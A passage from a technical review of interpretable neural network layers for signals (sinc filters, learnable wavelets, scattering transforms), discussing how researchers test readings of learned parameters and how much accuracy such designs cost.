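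*Towards Scalable AASIST* (2025) tested detectors on a harder collection of fakes, on which the original detector had an equal error rate of 27.58%. A pretrained front end with about 300 million parameters reduced this to 21.67% when it was fine-tuned and to 8.76% when it stayed frozen. Fine-tuning so many parameters on a much smaller dataset probably damaged what the front end had learned during pretraining. Freezing can evidently be the better choice for very large front ends as well as very small ones.

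These comparisons show how much accuracy a builder may lose by choosing a readable layer, but not that readability causes the loss. The pretrained model learned from far more data and performs many stages of processing that a sinc layer leaves to the back end. A fairer test of the sinc layer would put it at the front of an equally large network and pretrain that network on the same speech.

Scores collected in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* suggest that the extra data matter most. The audio spectrogram transformer, which has 87 million parameters, scored 41.9% on everyday sounds when trained from scratch, compared with 64.8% for the adaptive layer. After pretraining on AudioSet, it scored 86.8%. The paper took the pretrained models' scores from other studies and warns that these models are not directly comparable with its own.

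Pretraining helps much less when the pretraining recordings do not match the task. PANNs, a network pretrained on AudioSet's everyday sounds, scored 90.5% on a test of such sounds but only 8.4% on identifying speakers. Wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on speech, scored 41.5% on speakers and 58.4% on everyday sounds. The small adaptive layer did better than wav2vec 2.0 on everyday sounds. For heart traces, machine vibrations or underwater sound, a builder should therefore check what a pretrained model was trained on before assuming that it will beat a layer with a few dozen parameters.

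## Reading the trained parameters and testing the reading

A builder who gives up accuracy for a readable layer needs to read it correctly. We know from the formula roughly which band a filter passes, but a reading usually also explains why the filter is there, for example because voices resonate near that frequency, and that explanation needs separate evidence.

### Adding up the filters

SincNet's first layer has 160 cutoffs, too many to interpret one by one. Ravanelli and Bengio therefore add up the frequency responses of all 80 filters into a single curve, the cumulative frequency response. If one filter passes 100 to 300 Hz and another passes 200 to 600 Hz, their sum is 2 between 200 and 300 Hz and 1 over the rest of the two bands. The curve peaks where the most filters overlap.

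Ravanelli and Bengio trained SincNet to identify speakers and found three peaks in the combined frequency response of its filters. One was in the region of voice pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. Another was near 500 Hz, the average first formant of English vowels. (Formants are resonances of the vocal tract, numbered from the lowest up.) The third ran from 900 to 1,400 Hz and covered some second formants, such as the one at about 1,100 Hz in the vowel "a". The unconstrained network's filters also gave more weight to low frequencies, but their combined response had no clear peaks at the formants. Ravanelli and Bengio conclude that training adapted SincNet's filters to speaker identification.

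The curve counts filters and does not measure how much the back end uses them. Ho, Hung and Chen (2024), in *What do neural networks listen to?*, gave each sinc filter a learnable gain in a network that removes noise from speech. A few gains ended at zero. Those filters still have readable cutoffs but pass nothing to the rest of the network. Ho, Hung and Chen also warn that a low point in the curve does not mean those frequencies are unimportant. One filter may supply everything the back end needs from its band.

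### Why a match found afterwards is weak evidence

The three peaks match known properties of speech, but so would peaks at most nearby frequencies. Adult pitch ranges from roughly 85 to 255 Hz. In American men's vowels, average first formants range from about 270 to 730 Hz and second formants from about 840 to 2,290 Hz. Together these ranges cover 94% of the frequencies between 85 and 2,290 Hz, so a peak placed there at random would almost certainly fall in one of them. Naming the expected peaks before training would make a match more convincing. Training the same layer to recognise words instead of speakers would also test the interpretation. The pitch peak should then shrink, because English words depend little on pitch.

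The pattern may also come from the filters' starting values. SincNet's filters began with cutoffs spaced on the mel scale, and the published plot shows only the trained curves. When Ho and colleagues used the original SincNet layer in their own network, its curve barely changed during training. Some of SincNet's emphasis on low frequencies may therefore come from the mel scale, although that scale would not obviously produce three separate peaks.

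A medical example has more serious problems. In *Interpretable SincNet-based Deep Learning for Emotion Recognition from EEG brain activity*, Mayor-Torres, Ravanelli and colleagues (2021) recorded the brain waves of 88 adolescents, 40 of them autistic, while they looked at photographs of emotional faces. The researchers trained SincNet to identify the emotion in each photograph from the recordings. The summed filter response between 9 and 30 Hz was lower for the autistic participants. The researchers linked this to earlier findings that brain activity in these bands is weaker in autistic people.

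Those claims differ because the earlier studies measured the strength of brain waves, while the filters show which bands the network passes on. A network could well focus on a band because its weakness is informative. The statistics are also doubtful. The paper reports F values of 3.33 and 2.05 for the two parts of this range, with p-values of about 0.0003 and 0.001. With the stated degrees of freedom, those F values give p-values of about 0.07 and 0.16, neither of which is significant by the usual standard.

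### Planting a known cause

A stronger test uses data for which the right answer is known in advance. Ravanelli and Bengio added loud noise between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz to recorded sentences, then trained SincNet and an unconstrained network to recognise the speech. A correct reading should show that the network avoids this band. After one hour of speech, SincNet's curve already had a dip there, while the unconstrained network had only begun to favour lower frequencies. By the end of training, both curves had a hole in the noisy band.

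The noisy band contained plenty of energy, so the result shows that the curve does not simply follow the loudest parts of the signal. It is weaker evidence about the peaks, because a model can avoid a useless band without relying on the bands where the curve peaks. A researcher could test the 500 Hz peak by removing that band from the recordings and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing an equally wide band elsewhere.

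The experiment also shows that unconstrained filters can be inspected, since their summed curve showed the planted noise just as clearly by the end. Other researchers have also found readable filters in unconstrained layers. In *Multi-Span Acoustic Modelling using Raw Waveform Signals* (2019), many first-layer filters were narrow band-pass filters. Some had values close to zero along part of their length, which made them shorter, much as a wavelet layer shortens its filters. In *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016), most filters had a centre frequency below 2,500 Hz, and only a few had no clear centre.

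Analysts can use a similar method to describe deeper layers in hertz, even without a fixed formula. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes feeding random noise into a trained network and plotting the spectrum of each layer's output. Each filter in that network has only two coefficients, so the early layers respond to broad ranges of frequencies. Deeper layers combine these filters and respond to narrower bands, mostly below 20 Hz.

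More recent tests plant causes more carefully. *CENDRe* (2026) uses artificial signals with energy in three narrow bands: 70–75, 125–130 and 170–175 Hz. In some versions, one band is prominent but unrelated to the class, so a method that only finds strong frequencies will fail. *FLEXtime* (2024) explains a trained network's decisions by fitting a filterbank to it. Its test divides the frequency axis into 32 regions and places the informative content in known ones.

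Shortcuts are especially worth planting. A drone detector, for example, might learn the hum of the room where its training recordings were made and fail elsewhere. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) simulates such a shortcut with spectra whose overall slope predicts the class only in the training data, while rhythmic peaks predict it in both the training and test data. The researchers trained and tested a simple classifier on the full spectra, on the slope alone and on the peaks alone. Comparing the results identified the planted cause in this case and three simpler ones.

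Planted tests work only if the network uses the planted cause. *CENDRe* left out signals with several channels because a convolutional network would probably have learned the shapes of leftover low-frequency waves instead of the planted bands. An accurate reading of that network would have looked like a failure. Before concluding that a reading is wrong, a builder should remove the planted band and check that the network's accuracy drops.

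### Predicting the errors

Someone who understands what a network relies on should be able to predict some of its mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues tried this with SincDPNet, their small network for classifying bathroom sounds. Before training, they gave each of the seven classes a difficulty score based on five properties of its recordings, such as how much its clips varied and how much its spectrum overlapped with those of other classes. The correlation between this score and their smallest model's error rate was −0.07. With only seven classes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

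Overlap between pairs of classes was somewhat more useful. It had a correlation of 0.39 with how often the network confused the two classes. The correlation is in the expected direction, but it is modest evidence because seven classes form only 21 pairs, and with 21 independent pairs a correlation needs to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant.

Both predictions come from hand-designed measurements of the recordings, so they would be the same for any network. They test whether some sounds are hard to tell apart, not whether anyone has read the learned filters correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues also plotted how strongly each class activated each filter, which does depend on what the layer learned. They describe basin taps and impact sounds (doors, and walkers or crutches) as activating distinct groups of filters. This suggests the network should recognise them easily, but it recognised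 only 8.2% of basin-tap clips and 24.9% of door clips.

Elsewhere, the paper uses similar filter responses to explain why the network confuses doors with walkers. If the same plots can support both descriptions, they can explain almost any result after the fact. The plots also do not explain why the confusion went almost entirely one way. The network labelled 67.7% of door clips as walkers or crutches, but only 1.0% of walker and crutch clips as doors.

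Impact sounds caused 774 of the 1,209 errors and running water caused 406, although the researchers had expected running water to cause most of them. They suspect that pooling after the filters discards the fine timing that separates a door from a walker. Nobody could see this from the cutoffs. A larger SincDPNet, with 59 filters instead of 25 and a bigger back end, recognised 85.2% of basin taps and 69.0% of doors in the same recordings, so the errors depend heavily on the network as well as on the sounds.

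A more direct test would rank pairs of classes by how similar the trained filters' outputs are for the two classes, record that ranking, and only then count how often the model confuses each pair in a new bathroom. Repeating the ranking with the untrained filters would show whether training made it a better predictor of the confusions.

### Changing a parameter by hand

A person who knows what a parameter does should be able to change it and predict the effect. Frusque and Fink (2022) did this in *Robust Time Series Denoising with Learnable Wavelet Packet Transform* with a network that removes noise. The network is modeled on a standard method that splits a signal into a low-frequency and a high-frequency band, then keeps splitting each band the same way, giving 32 bands after five rounds. Structured signals tend to produce a few large values in these bands, and noise produces many small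 ones. The method sets the small values to zero and reassembles the signal.

In the network, a learned threshold γ decides what counts as small:

η(x) = x · [1 / (1 + exp(10(x + γ))) + 1 / (1 + exp(−10(x − γ)))]

With γ = 1, a value of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.003, while 1.5 becomes about 1.49. The model has 62 thresholds and 992 filter coefficients. The filters start as a standard wavelet, but training adjusts every coefficient freely, so only the thresholds have a simple meaning.

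Frusque and Fink trained the network on artificial signals with a noise level of 0.2 and then tested it at levels from 0.1 to 1. If the noise becomes five times as strong, the values it produces should be about five times as large, so multiplying every threshold by five should remove them. The network did poorly at the new noise levels until its thresholds were adjusted this way. It then outperformed every other method, including the standard method with its threshold recalculated for each noise level. At the highest level, it was up to ten times better than ordinary deep networks.

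This is good evidence that the thresholds work as labeled, because the adjustment followed from their meaning and involved no retraining. The comparison with ordinary networks is less fair, since the adjustment requires knowing the noise level, which the other networks were not given. A stronger test would try several multipliers, because the error should be lowest near the predicted one. In a second experiment with airport noise, Frusque and Fink estimated the multiplier from the background noise at the start of each recording. The adjusted network again had the lowest error, but they don't report a result for the unadjusted one, so the benefit of the adjustment there is unknown.

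A related test is to predict which way the parameters will move when the model is retrained on different data. Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, so their voices resonate at higher frequencies. Fainberg, Klejch and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on adults' speech, then retrained only its 80 sinc cutoffs on children's speech, leaving about nine million other parameters unchanged (*Acoustic Model Adaptation from Raw Waveforms with SincNet*, 2019). The filters moved to higher frequencies, as expected, and the word error rate fell from 68.19% to 31.65%.

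The shift also closely resembled a standard correction for vocal tract length, which maps old frequencies to new ones using a few straight lines. In another experiment, the researchers adapted the recogniser to individual children. Retraining the cutoffs reduced the error rate from 59.06% to 20.34%, while retraining only the strength of each filter's output reduced it to 32.37%. The positions of the bands therefore seem to matter as well as their strength, though retraining the cutoffs also adjusted twice as many parameters. These results are much better evidence than the three peaks in SincNet's curve, because the direction of the change was predictable from the physics of the voice.

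### Training the layer again

If the task determines a parameter's value, training from different starting points should produce similar values. Fainberg and colleagues tried three starting points for the 40 filters in their adult recogniser. One bank started on the mel scale, another started at random, and the third started with every filter covering the same band from 30 to 80 Hz. Training spread the identical filters into a roughly mel-like arrangement, but the random bank stayed nearly evenly spaced, as it had begun. The error rates were 30.6%, 30.3% and 30.2%. Since very different banks worked almost equally well, the task does not require the filter positions found in any one of them. Anderson and colleagues found a similar dependence on starting values in their tests on speech and birdsong.

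The upward shift for children came from the bank that started with identical filters. Repeating the experiment with the other two banks would show whether the shift is reproducible even though the filter positions are not. If it is, comparing a layer before and after it adapts to new data may be more informative than interpreting its values once.

Even the broad emphasis of a filterbank can change between versions of the same layer. In the noise-removal network of Ho and colleagues, the original sinc layer favoured low frequencies, while their modified version favoured middle ones. The modified version started from random cutoffs and stored each cutoff as a fraction of the highest frequency, which lets training move it further. An analyst could have written a plausible account of what noise removal requires from either layer alone, but the two accounts would have disagreed. The modified layer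 gave better speech quality, scoring 3.03 on the standard PESQ scale against 2.75 for the original, which is some reason to prefer the account based on it.

In *EEGminer*, Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2021) got more consistent results on one of their three tasks, which was to distinguish listening to music from resting using brain recordings from 761 people. Every filter started with the same wide band centred on 23 Hz, so differences between the trained filters could not come from different starting points. The model had only 113 parameters, including a single weight for each filter's output, which shows directly how much that output counts. The researchers trained the model ten times, leaving out different participants each time, and found similar filters in every run.

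On the other two tasks, telling female from male listeners and positive from negative emotions, they found it difficult to average the important features across runs, so they showed the run with the highest validation score. That run may be the most accurate, but a reader cannot tell whether its filters would appear again. Even the consistent result comes from a fairly easy test of stability, because any two of the ten runs shared most of their participants. Training on two separate groups of people would be a harder test.

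### Giving the reading to experts

A layer for medicine is readable only if doctors can use the reading. In the speaker, bathroom and autism studies, the researchers who built the network also interpreted it, as did Ámon and colleagues when they matched a heartbeat wavelet to the P wave. People who know what their network is supposed to find can easily see it in the parameters.

An independent test could show cardiologists the wavelets from several heartbeat detectors, some trained with shuffled labels. If the cardiologists cannot tell which wavelets came from detectors trained on the correct labels, the wavelets' resemblance to medical knowledge is little evidence of how a detector classifies heartbeats. Shuffled labels are an especially useful control for this layer because its reconstruction penalty favors wavelets that fit a heartbeat, whether or not they help classify it.

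In another test, the cardiologists could predict which heartbeats the detector will get wrong, but only half of the cardiologists would see the wavelets. A control group is essential because, in the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people who could see a model's coefficients were often worse at correcting its mistakes.

### Finding familiar operations in an ordinary network

Analysts can also look for recognisable signal processing in a network that has no fixed formula. In *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019) studied DEERNet, which calculates distances within a molecule from an oscillating magnetic signal. Faster oscillations mean shorter distances. The simplest version of DEERNet has two fully connected layers. Its inputs are ordered by time and its outputs by distance, but the units between them are in no particular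 order, so the first layer's weights look like noise.

Descrambling mixes the outputs of these units with a matrix P and immediately undoes the mixing, which leaves the network's calculation unchanged. A program searches for the P that makes the mixed outputs as smooth as possible, by minimising

‖D · P · W · X‖²

Here X contains the training signals, W contains the first layer's weights, and D takes the second derivative, which is large for jagged curves. P has to be a rotation, since otherwise the program could make everything perfectly smooth by setting P to zero.

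Descrambling showed that the first layer removed high-frequency noise and the constant background. It also seemed to rescale the frequencies, apparently because the oscillation frequency depends on the cube of the distance. The second layer resembled a Fourier transform, mapping fast oscillations to short distances. Training produced these operations from random starting values in ten minutes.

Some of this structure may come from the method itself. For any layer, the rotation that makes the outputs smoothest turns their main patterns into sine waves, so sine waves across the hidden units are not evidence that training produced them. But the rotation cannot change how strongly the first layer passes each input frequency, so this objection does not apply to the noise and background filters.

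Amey and colleagues checked their account by building a replica from two standard filters and a matrix. It performed about as well as DEERNet, though the filters' bands sometimes needed adjusting. But they calculated the matrix from example signals and their correct distances rather than copying it from DEERNet. The replica therefore shows that these steps can solve the problem, but not that DEERNet uses them.

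The researchers also descrambled the first layer of a network that removes noise from speech. About half of the layer, measured by matrix norm, acted as a gentle low-pass filter. The rest appeared to combine frequencies across moments in time, and the researchers left its exact role to specialists. They called the amount of expertise they needed to interpret DEERNet "discomfiting" and acknowledged that a non-specialist might still find the descrambled weights unreadable. Reading a sinc layer's cutoffs requires no such expertise, but the cutoffs describe only the first layer of a network, whereas the researchers used descrambling to interpret both of DEERNet's layers.

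## Dealing with the rest of the network

In the smallest version of SincDPNet, Chowdhury and colleagues' network for bathroom sounds, the readable layer has 50 of the 2,848 parameters, or 1.76%. The other 2,798 are in the convolutional layers and final classifier, which turn 25 bands of sound into a decision. None of these parameters is a frequency in hertz, so someone who reads every cutoff correctly knows which bands go into the decision but not how the network makes it.

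The percentage slightly understates the layer's contribution. An unconstrained layer with 25 filters of 401 coefficients would have 10,025 parameters, or 78% of the whole network, so the sinc formula removed most of the parameters that would otherwise have been opaque. The percentage also depends on the size of the back end, and is about 15% in the rational Gaussian heartbeat detector but only 0.84% in the most accurate SincDPNet, which has 118 cutoffs among 14,040 parameters.

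### What readable inputs reveal about a decision

Readable filters show what a network cannot have used. If no filter passes sound above 6,000 Hz, then no decision depends on those frequencies, apart from a little leakage. Readable filters also let an engineer silence one frequency band at a time and see whether the network's label for a clip changes. This takes 25 runs, and silencing every pair of bands takes another 300. If removing the band around 900 Hz changes the label from "shower" to "flush", that band mattered for that clip. This evidence is imperfect because a shower with a missing band is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be reacting to that unfamiliarity.

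The cutoffs do not show how the network weighs the bands against each other. SincNet has the same kind of filters as the smallest SincDPNet but a much larger back end. It recognised 83.6% of basin taps in the unfamiliar bathroom, compared with 8.2% for the smallest SincDPNet, a difference that readers could not have predicted from the two networks' cutoffs.

SincDPNet's last step is a simple weighted sum of 48 numbers for each of the seven classes, with 343 parameters including biases. This step would be easy to interpret if we knew what the 48 numbers represented, but each is the average of a learned pattern over time and frequency. Plotting the numbers can also be misleading. Chowdhury and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that plots similar clips near each other, and found that basin taps formed a compact group despite their low recognition rate.

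Explaining the network's decisions therefore requires changing the back end as well. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and most keep some connection to wavelets.

### A network that is a wavelet transform throughout

Michau, Frusque and Fink (2021), in *Fully Learnable Deep Wavelet Transform for Unsupervised Monitoring of High-Frequency Time Series*, built a network that has no ordinary layers and follows the standard fast wavelet transform. At each level, a pair of filters splits the signal into a slowly varying part and a quickly varying part, and the network keeps every second sample of each. It sets small values in the quick part to zero, as in the noise-removal network of Frusque and Fink, and splits the slow part again at the next level. A mirror-image series of steps then rebuilds the signal.

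Each level needs four filters, but training adjusts only one of them, h, which has eight coefficients. The others follow from it by reversing the order of the coefficients and changing the sign of every second one. For example, the filter for the quick part is

g[n] = (−1)ⁿ h[−n]

Each level also learns two thresholds, one for positive values and one for negative values, which brings the total to 10 parameters per level. A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 samples and allows 17 levels, or 170 parameters.

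Training needs no labels. It minimises the average reconstruction error plus the average size of the wavelet coefficients, so the network learns to represent its training sounds accurately with few large coefficients. An unfamiliar sound should then be harder to reconstruct or need more large coefficients.

Michau and colleagues tested this on recordings of 16 valves, pumps, fans and slide rails, each at three levels of factory noise. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that the method ranks a faulty recording as more abnormal than a healthy one.

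| Method | Valves | Pumps | Fans | Slide rails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable wavelet cascade | 92.8 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Cascade with fixed wavelets, no thresholds | 92.7 | 77.9 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| Cascade with all four filters free | 93.0 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| Fixed scattering transform | 78.6 | 90.6 | 84.9 | 96.8 | 87.7 |
| Best ordinary convolutional network | 91.1 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 87.4 | 81.4 |
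| Earlier network on mel features | 61.3 | 72.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 |

Freeing all four filters more than triples the number of parameters, to 578, and lowers the average by three points, so the constraint helped here. Most of the drop comes from the pumps. The paper does not report how much the results vary between training runs.

A separate classifier with 50 neurons makes the final decision, using 36 numbers that summarise each recording, such as the average and largest coefficient at each level. If each neuron has a weight for every number, the classifier has 1,800 of these weights, more than ten times the transform's 170 parameters. Michau and colleagues got similar results with other classifiers, including one that draws a single ellipsoid around the healthy recordings and classifies everything outside it as abnormal. That one is probably the better choice for a builder who cares about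 readability.

Their second task needed no classifier. They trained one cascade for each of five bird species and assigned each recording to the species whose cascade had the lowest combined error and coefficient size. With 18 levels per cascade, the whole system has 900 parameters, and its classifications are easy to explain. A song is labelled nightingale, for example, because the nightingale's wavelets described it best. The system was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 70.4% for an earlier wavelet method. The data were 115 pieces cut from only three long recordings per species, so training and test pieces probably came from the same recordings.

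Some of the learned values are informative. On one slide rail, the levels with the highest frequencies had large thresholds that removed almost everything, and their filters stayed close to their starting values. An engineer can conclude that the network removes those frequencies as noise and that the filters at those levels can be ignored. Two healthy recordings of the same rail had most of their content two levels apart, a factor of four in frequency. The researchers interpreted this as two operating modes, but they couldn't check because the data have no labels for operating mode.

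### Fixed wavelets applied twice

The scattering transform in the table comes within a point of the learnable cascade without learning any filters. Its first step resembles LEAF's. It convolves the signal x with a complex wavelet ψ₁, takes the modulus (the size of the result, ignoring its place in the cycle) and averages with a smoothing curve φ:

S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

The asterisk stands for convolution. Without the modulus, the positive and negative swings would cancel and the average would be close to zero. The averaging makes S₁ nearly the same when the signal shifts slightly, but it also discards any change faster than the smoothing window. To recover those changes, the transform applies a second wavelet before averaging:

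S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

Suppose a drone's 4,000 Hz whine pulses 20 times a second. Averaged over a second, S₁ shows a strong band at 4,000 Hz but does not show whether the whine is pulsing or steady. S₂ is close to zero for a steady whine, but large for this pulsing one when ψ₂ is tuned to 20 Hz. Every coefficient can be described this way, for example as "the band at 4,000 Hz gets louder and softer 20 times a second".

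For images, each wavelet has a size and an angle instead of a frequency. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) used four sizes and eight angles on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their transform produces 1,539 numbers at each of 14 × 14 positions, or about 302,000 per photograph, twice the number of pixel values in the photograph. Each number has a meaning, but there are far too many for anyone to read.

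Zarka and colleagues kept the transform fixed and varied what came after it. They compared the results with AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning standard in computer vision.

| After the fixed scattering transform | Correct class ranked first |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 26.1% |
| Classifier with two hidden layers of 4,096 units | 42.0% |
| Learned dictionary, then a linear classifier | 51.6% |
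| Learned dictionary, then the two hidden layers | 59.2% |
| The same, with an extra unconstrained matrix | 62.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% |

The dictionary D is a table of 2,048 patterns. At each position in the image, the network describes the scattering numbers β, after a learned reduction from 1,539 to 256, as a sum of a few patterns. It looks for the amounts α that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … ), with every α at least 0

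The second term penalises using many patterns, and about 80 of the 2,048 were in use at a time. The reconstruction of β from those patterns has an error about half the length of β itself. When the researchers gave the classifier this reconstruction instead of the original, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 56.9%, so most of what the dictionary discarded seems not to have helped classification.

The result for the extra matrix in the table is one of the few direct measurements of how much accuracy is lost by keeping a calculation meaningful. The 12 layers that compute α normally reuse the dictionary at every step, so their output closely approximates the solution of the formula. Letting training choose a second matrix for those steps raised accuracy by 3.6 points, but the output no longer minimised the formula. The researchers could not say what it computed, so they kept the less accurate version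 that reuses the dictionary.

Even the version Zarka and colleagues prefer is not readable as a whole. The two hidden layers and the output layer together have at least 21 million weights, compared with about 4 million in all the other trained parts. A simpler predecessor, *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), had already matched AlexNet by adding three small learned layers between the fixed transform and a similar classifier. Zarka and colleagues developed the dictionary partly because nobody could explain mathematically what those three layers did.

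To match a stronger network, researchers had to put learned steps between the wavelets. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, used the rule

xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the output of layer j, W is a fixed set of wavelets, and Pⱼ is a learned matrix that mixes the channels at each position. A channel is one filtered copy of the image, such as its fine horizontal edges. On ImageNet, the error rate of a linear classifier fell from 73.0% with plain scattering to 35.9% with the mixing matrices. It fell further, to 30.1%, when each layer also passed on its output without the modulus, so that later layers could still use exact positions. ResNet-18, a small standard network from 2015, has an error rate of 30.2%.

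Every spatial filter in this network is a known wavelet, so learning these filters seems unnecessary for reaching ResNet-18's accuracy. But the learned matrices have no labels, and a single one can have more than 260,000 entries. After one mixing step, a channel might be 0.4 times the horizontal edges minus 0.3 times the blue diagonal ones, but after eleven steps, nobody has a name for what a channel represents. The network is easier to analyse mathematically than ResNet-18, which was the researchers' aim, but the part that a person can interpret contains none of the learned parameters.

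Two smaller findings are useful to anyone building on scattering. In *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), training also adjusts the wavelets. On small colour photographs, going from 8 to 16 filters per scale improved accuracy when the filters were learned but reduced it when they were fixed. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) covers tasks that need an output for every pixel, where position matters most. Keeping the information that the modulus discards improved results by 1.03 decibels. Learned gates, meant to select important places in the image, converged to one constant per scale and added only 0.02 decibels.

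### Computing the weights instead of training them

Ordinary weights are hard to explain partly because training sets them to whatever reduces the error. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) instead calculated each layer's weights once, from the statistics of the previous layer's output. They used the structure of LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits.

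Their convolutional layers use the Saab transform. For the first layer, a program collects all the 5 × 5 patches in the training images and separates out each patch's average brightness. Principal component analysis then finds the patterns along which the patches vary most, and those patterns become the filters. The method needs no labels, and a few hundred images are enough to get stable filters.

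The transform also prevents ReLU from setting negative outputs to zero, an effect that makes a chain of layers hard to analyse. A filter of norm 1 cannot give an output below −‖x‖ for a patch x, so Kuo and colleagues add to every output a constant at least as large as the largest patch norm. No output is then negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the convolution is just a change of coordinates. The second layer repeats the process on the pooled output of the first.

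The later layers do need labels. The program divides the examples of each digit into 12 clusters, which roughly correspond to ways of writing it, and uses least squares to map 375 features to the resulting 120 clusters. Two more least-squares steps map these clusters to the ten digits.

| How the weights are set | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| All calculated | 97.2% | 62% |
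| Filters calculated, later layers trained | 98.4% | 64% |
| All trained | 99.9% | 68% |

The trained network scored 99.9% on digits, but LeNet-5 usually reaches about 99%, so the gap there may be overstated. On photographs, calculating the filters lowered accuracy by four percentage points, and calculating the later layers lowered it by another two.

Knowing where a weight came from, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, is different from knowing what it means. Principal components come in a fixed order, so two runs on the same data give the same filters, whereas the order of units in an ordinary network is arbitrary. The first filters are also recognisable as simple strokes. But the first least-squares step alone has 45,120 weights, and each can be explained only as part of the best fit. The calculated design also did not protect the network from attack. Small changes to the images,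 chosen with knowledge of the weights, reduced its accuracy on digits to 2%, the same as for the trained network.

A follow-up, *From Two-Class Linear Discriminant Analysis to Interpretable Multilayer Perceptron Design* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), gave the hidden units meanings as well. Its method can represent the rule that the additive model earlier could not, in which either of two frequency bands alone indicates a drone but both together indicate a lawnmower. Sounds fall into four clusters: neither band loud, only the first, only the second, and both. Two straight lines separate the clusters, and each line gets two hidden units, one for each side.

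The next layer has one unit per cluster. Each unit gives a weight of 1 to the sides of the lines on which its cluster lies and −1,000 to the opposite sides, so ReLU sets the unit's output to zero everywhere else. The output layer connects the units for the two single-band clusters to "drone" and the unit for the double-band cluster to "lawnmower". Every unit then has a description, such as "first band loud, second band quiet", and every weight can be explained.

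The number of descriptions grows quickly, though, because separating every pair among G clusters can take G(G − 1) units in the first hidden layer. That is 380 units for 20 clusters and 14,280 for 120. Lin and colleagues reduce the number by deleting one line at a time as long as few training examples change sides. The method therefore best suits a back end with a few well-separated clusters, and the heartbeat detector's ten features would be a natural place to try it.

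### Distilling a large network into a small one

A builder can also train an accurate opaque network and use it to find a simple model. *Adaptive Wavelet Distillation from Neural Networks through Interpretations* (Ha, Singh and colleagues, 2021) starts with a trained network and learns a wavelet transform. The transform must rebuild the signals, describe them with few large coefficients, and make the network's output depend on only a few of those coefficients. To enforce the last requirement, the method scores how much each coefficient affects the output and penalises transforms that spread the scores widely. A simple model then makes predictions from the wavelets, without the network.

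One of their tests came from cosmology. Matter between the Earth and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' images, and maps of this distortion contain information about how much matter the universe holds. The researchers filtered simulated maps with the learned wavelets, counted the peaks of different heights, and estimated the amount of matter from the counts. These estimates were more accurate than those from the neural network that had guided the choice of wavelets.

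The result shows that a large network can help find a readable model even if nobody can read the network. The method also avoids Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations, because the small model makes the predictions itself. If the importance scores are wrong, the wavelets may be poorly chosen and accuracy may suffer, but the reader still sees the model in use. The method needs a simple predictor that suits the task. Cosmologists already knew that peaks in these maps were informative, but no comparable shortcut exists for recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

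### A single layer of adjustable averages

Ataei and Wang (2025), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Networks Using Complex Lehmer Transform*, drop wavelets and simplify the units. Each unit calculates a kind of average of its positive inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

(w₁x₁ˢ + w₂x₂ˢ + …) / (w₁x₁ˢ⁻¹ + w₂x₂ˢ⁻¹ + …)

Training adjusts the positive weights w and the exponent s, which determines whether large or small inputs count more. With equal weights and inputs of 1 and 3, the result is 1.5 for s = 0, 2 for s = 1 (the ordinary average) and 2.5 for s = 2. Very large values of s give the maximum, and very negative ones give the minimum. A second version makes s a complex number, which adds an oscillating term that is harder to interpret.

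With three such units and an output layer, the network correctly classified 95% of flowers in the Iris collection, 99% of wines by origin and 94% of breast tumours. On Iris, which has four measurements per flower, the simpler version needs only about 27 parameters. Ataei and Wang call the accuracy competitive, but their results table includes no other methods, and ordinary linear classifiers also do very well on these small collections. With ordinary convolutional layers in front, the two versions scored 97% and 98% on handwritten digits. This arrangement is the reverse of using a sinc layer, since the last stage has a readable formula but its input features do not.

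The formula can also mislead readers, because raising an input can lower the output even though all the weights are positive. With s = 2 and equal weights, inputs of 0.5 and 2.5 give 2.17, but raising the smaller input to 1 lowers the output to 2.07. The output is sure to rise with each input only when s is between 0 and 1. A builder should plot each unit's output against each input before describing the unit.

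### How much accuracy each approach costs

The approaches differ in the difficulty of the tasks they have handled and in what they leave unreadable. Scattering appears twice in the table because learning the mixing matrices changes both.

| Approach | Hardest task | Compared with an ordinary network | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable wavelet cascade | machine faults in factory noise | 7 points ahead (AUC) | all 170 parameters, but not the separate fault classifier |
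| Fixed scattering, linear classifier | ImageNet | 43 points behind ResNet-18 | each feature and weight, though there are too many to take in |
| Scattering with learned mixing | ImageNet | level with ResNet-18 | the fixed filters, but none of the learned matrices |
| Weights calculated from data | CIFAR-10 | 6 points behind | how each weight was calculated, and the simplest filters |
| Wavelet distillation | cosmological maps | ahead | the wavelets and the peak counts |
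| Lehmer units | handwritten digits | no comparison | everything on small tables of data, only the last stage on digits |

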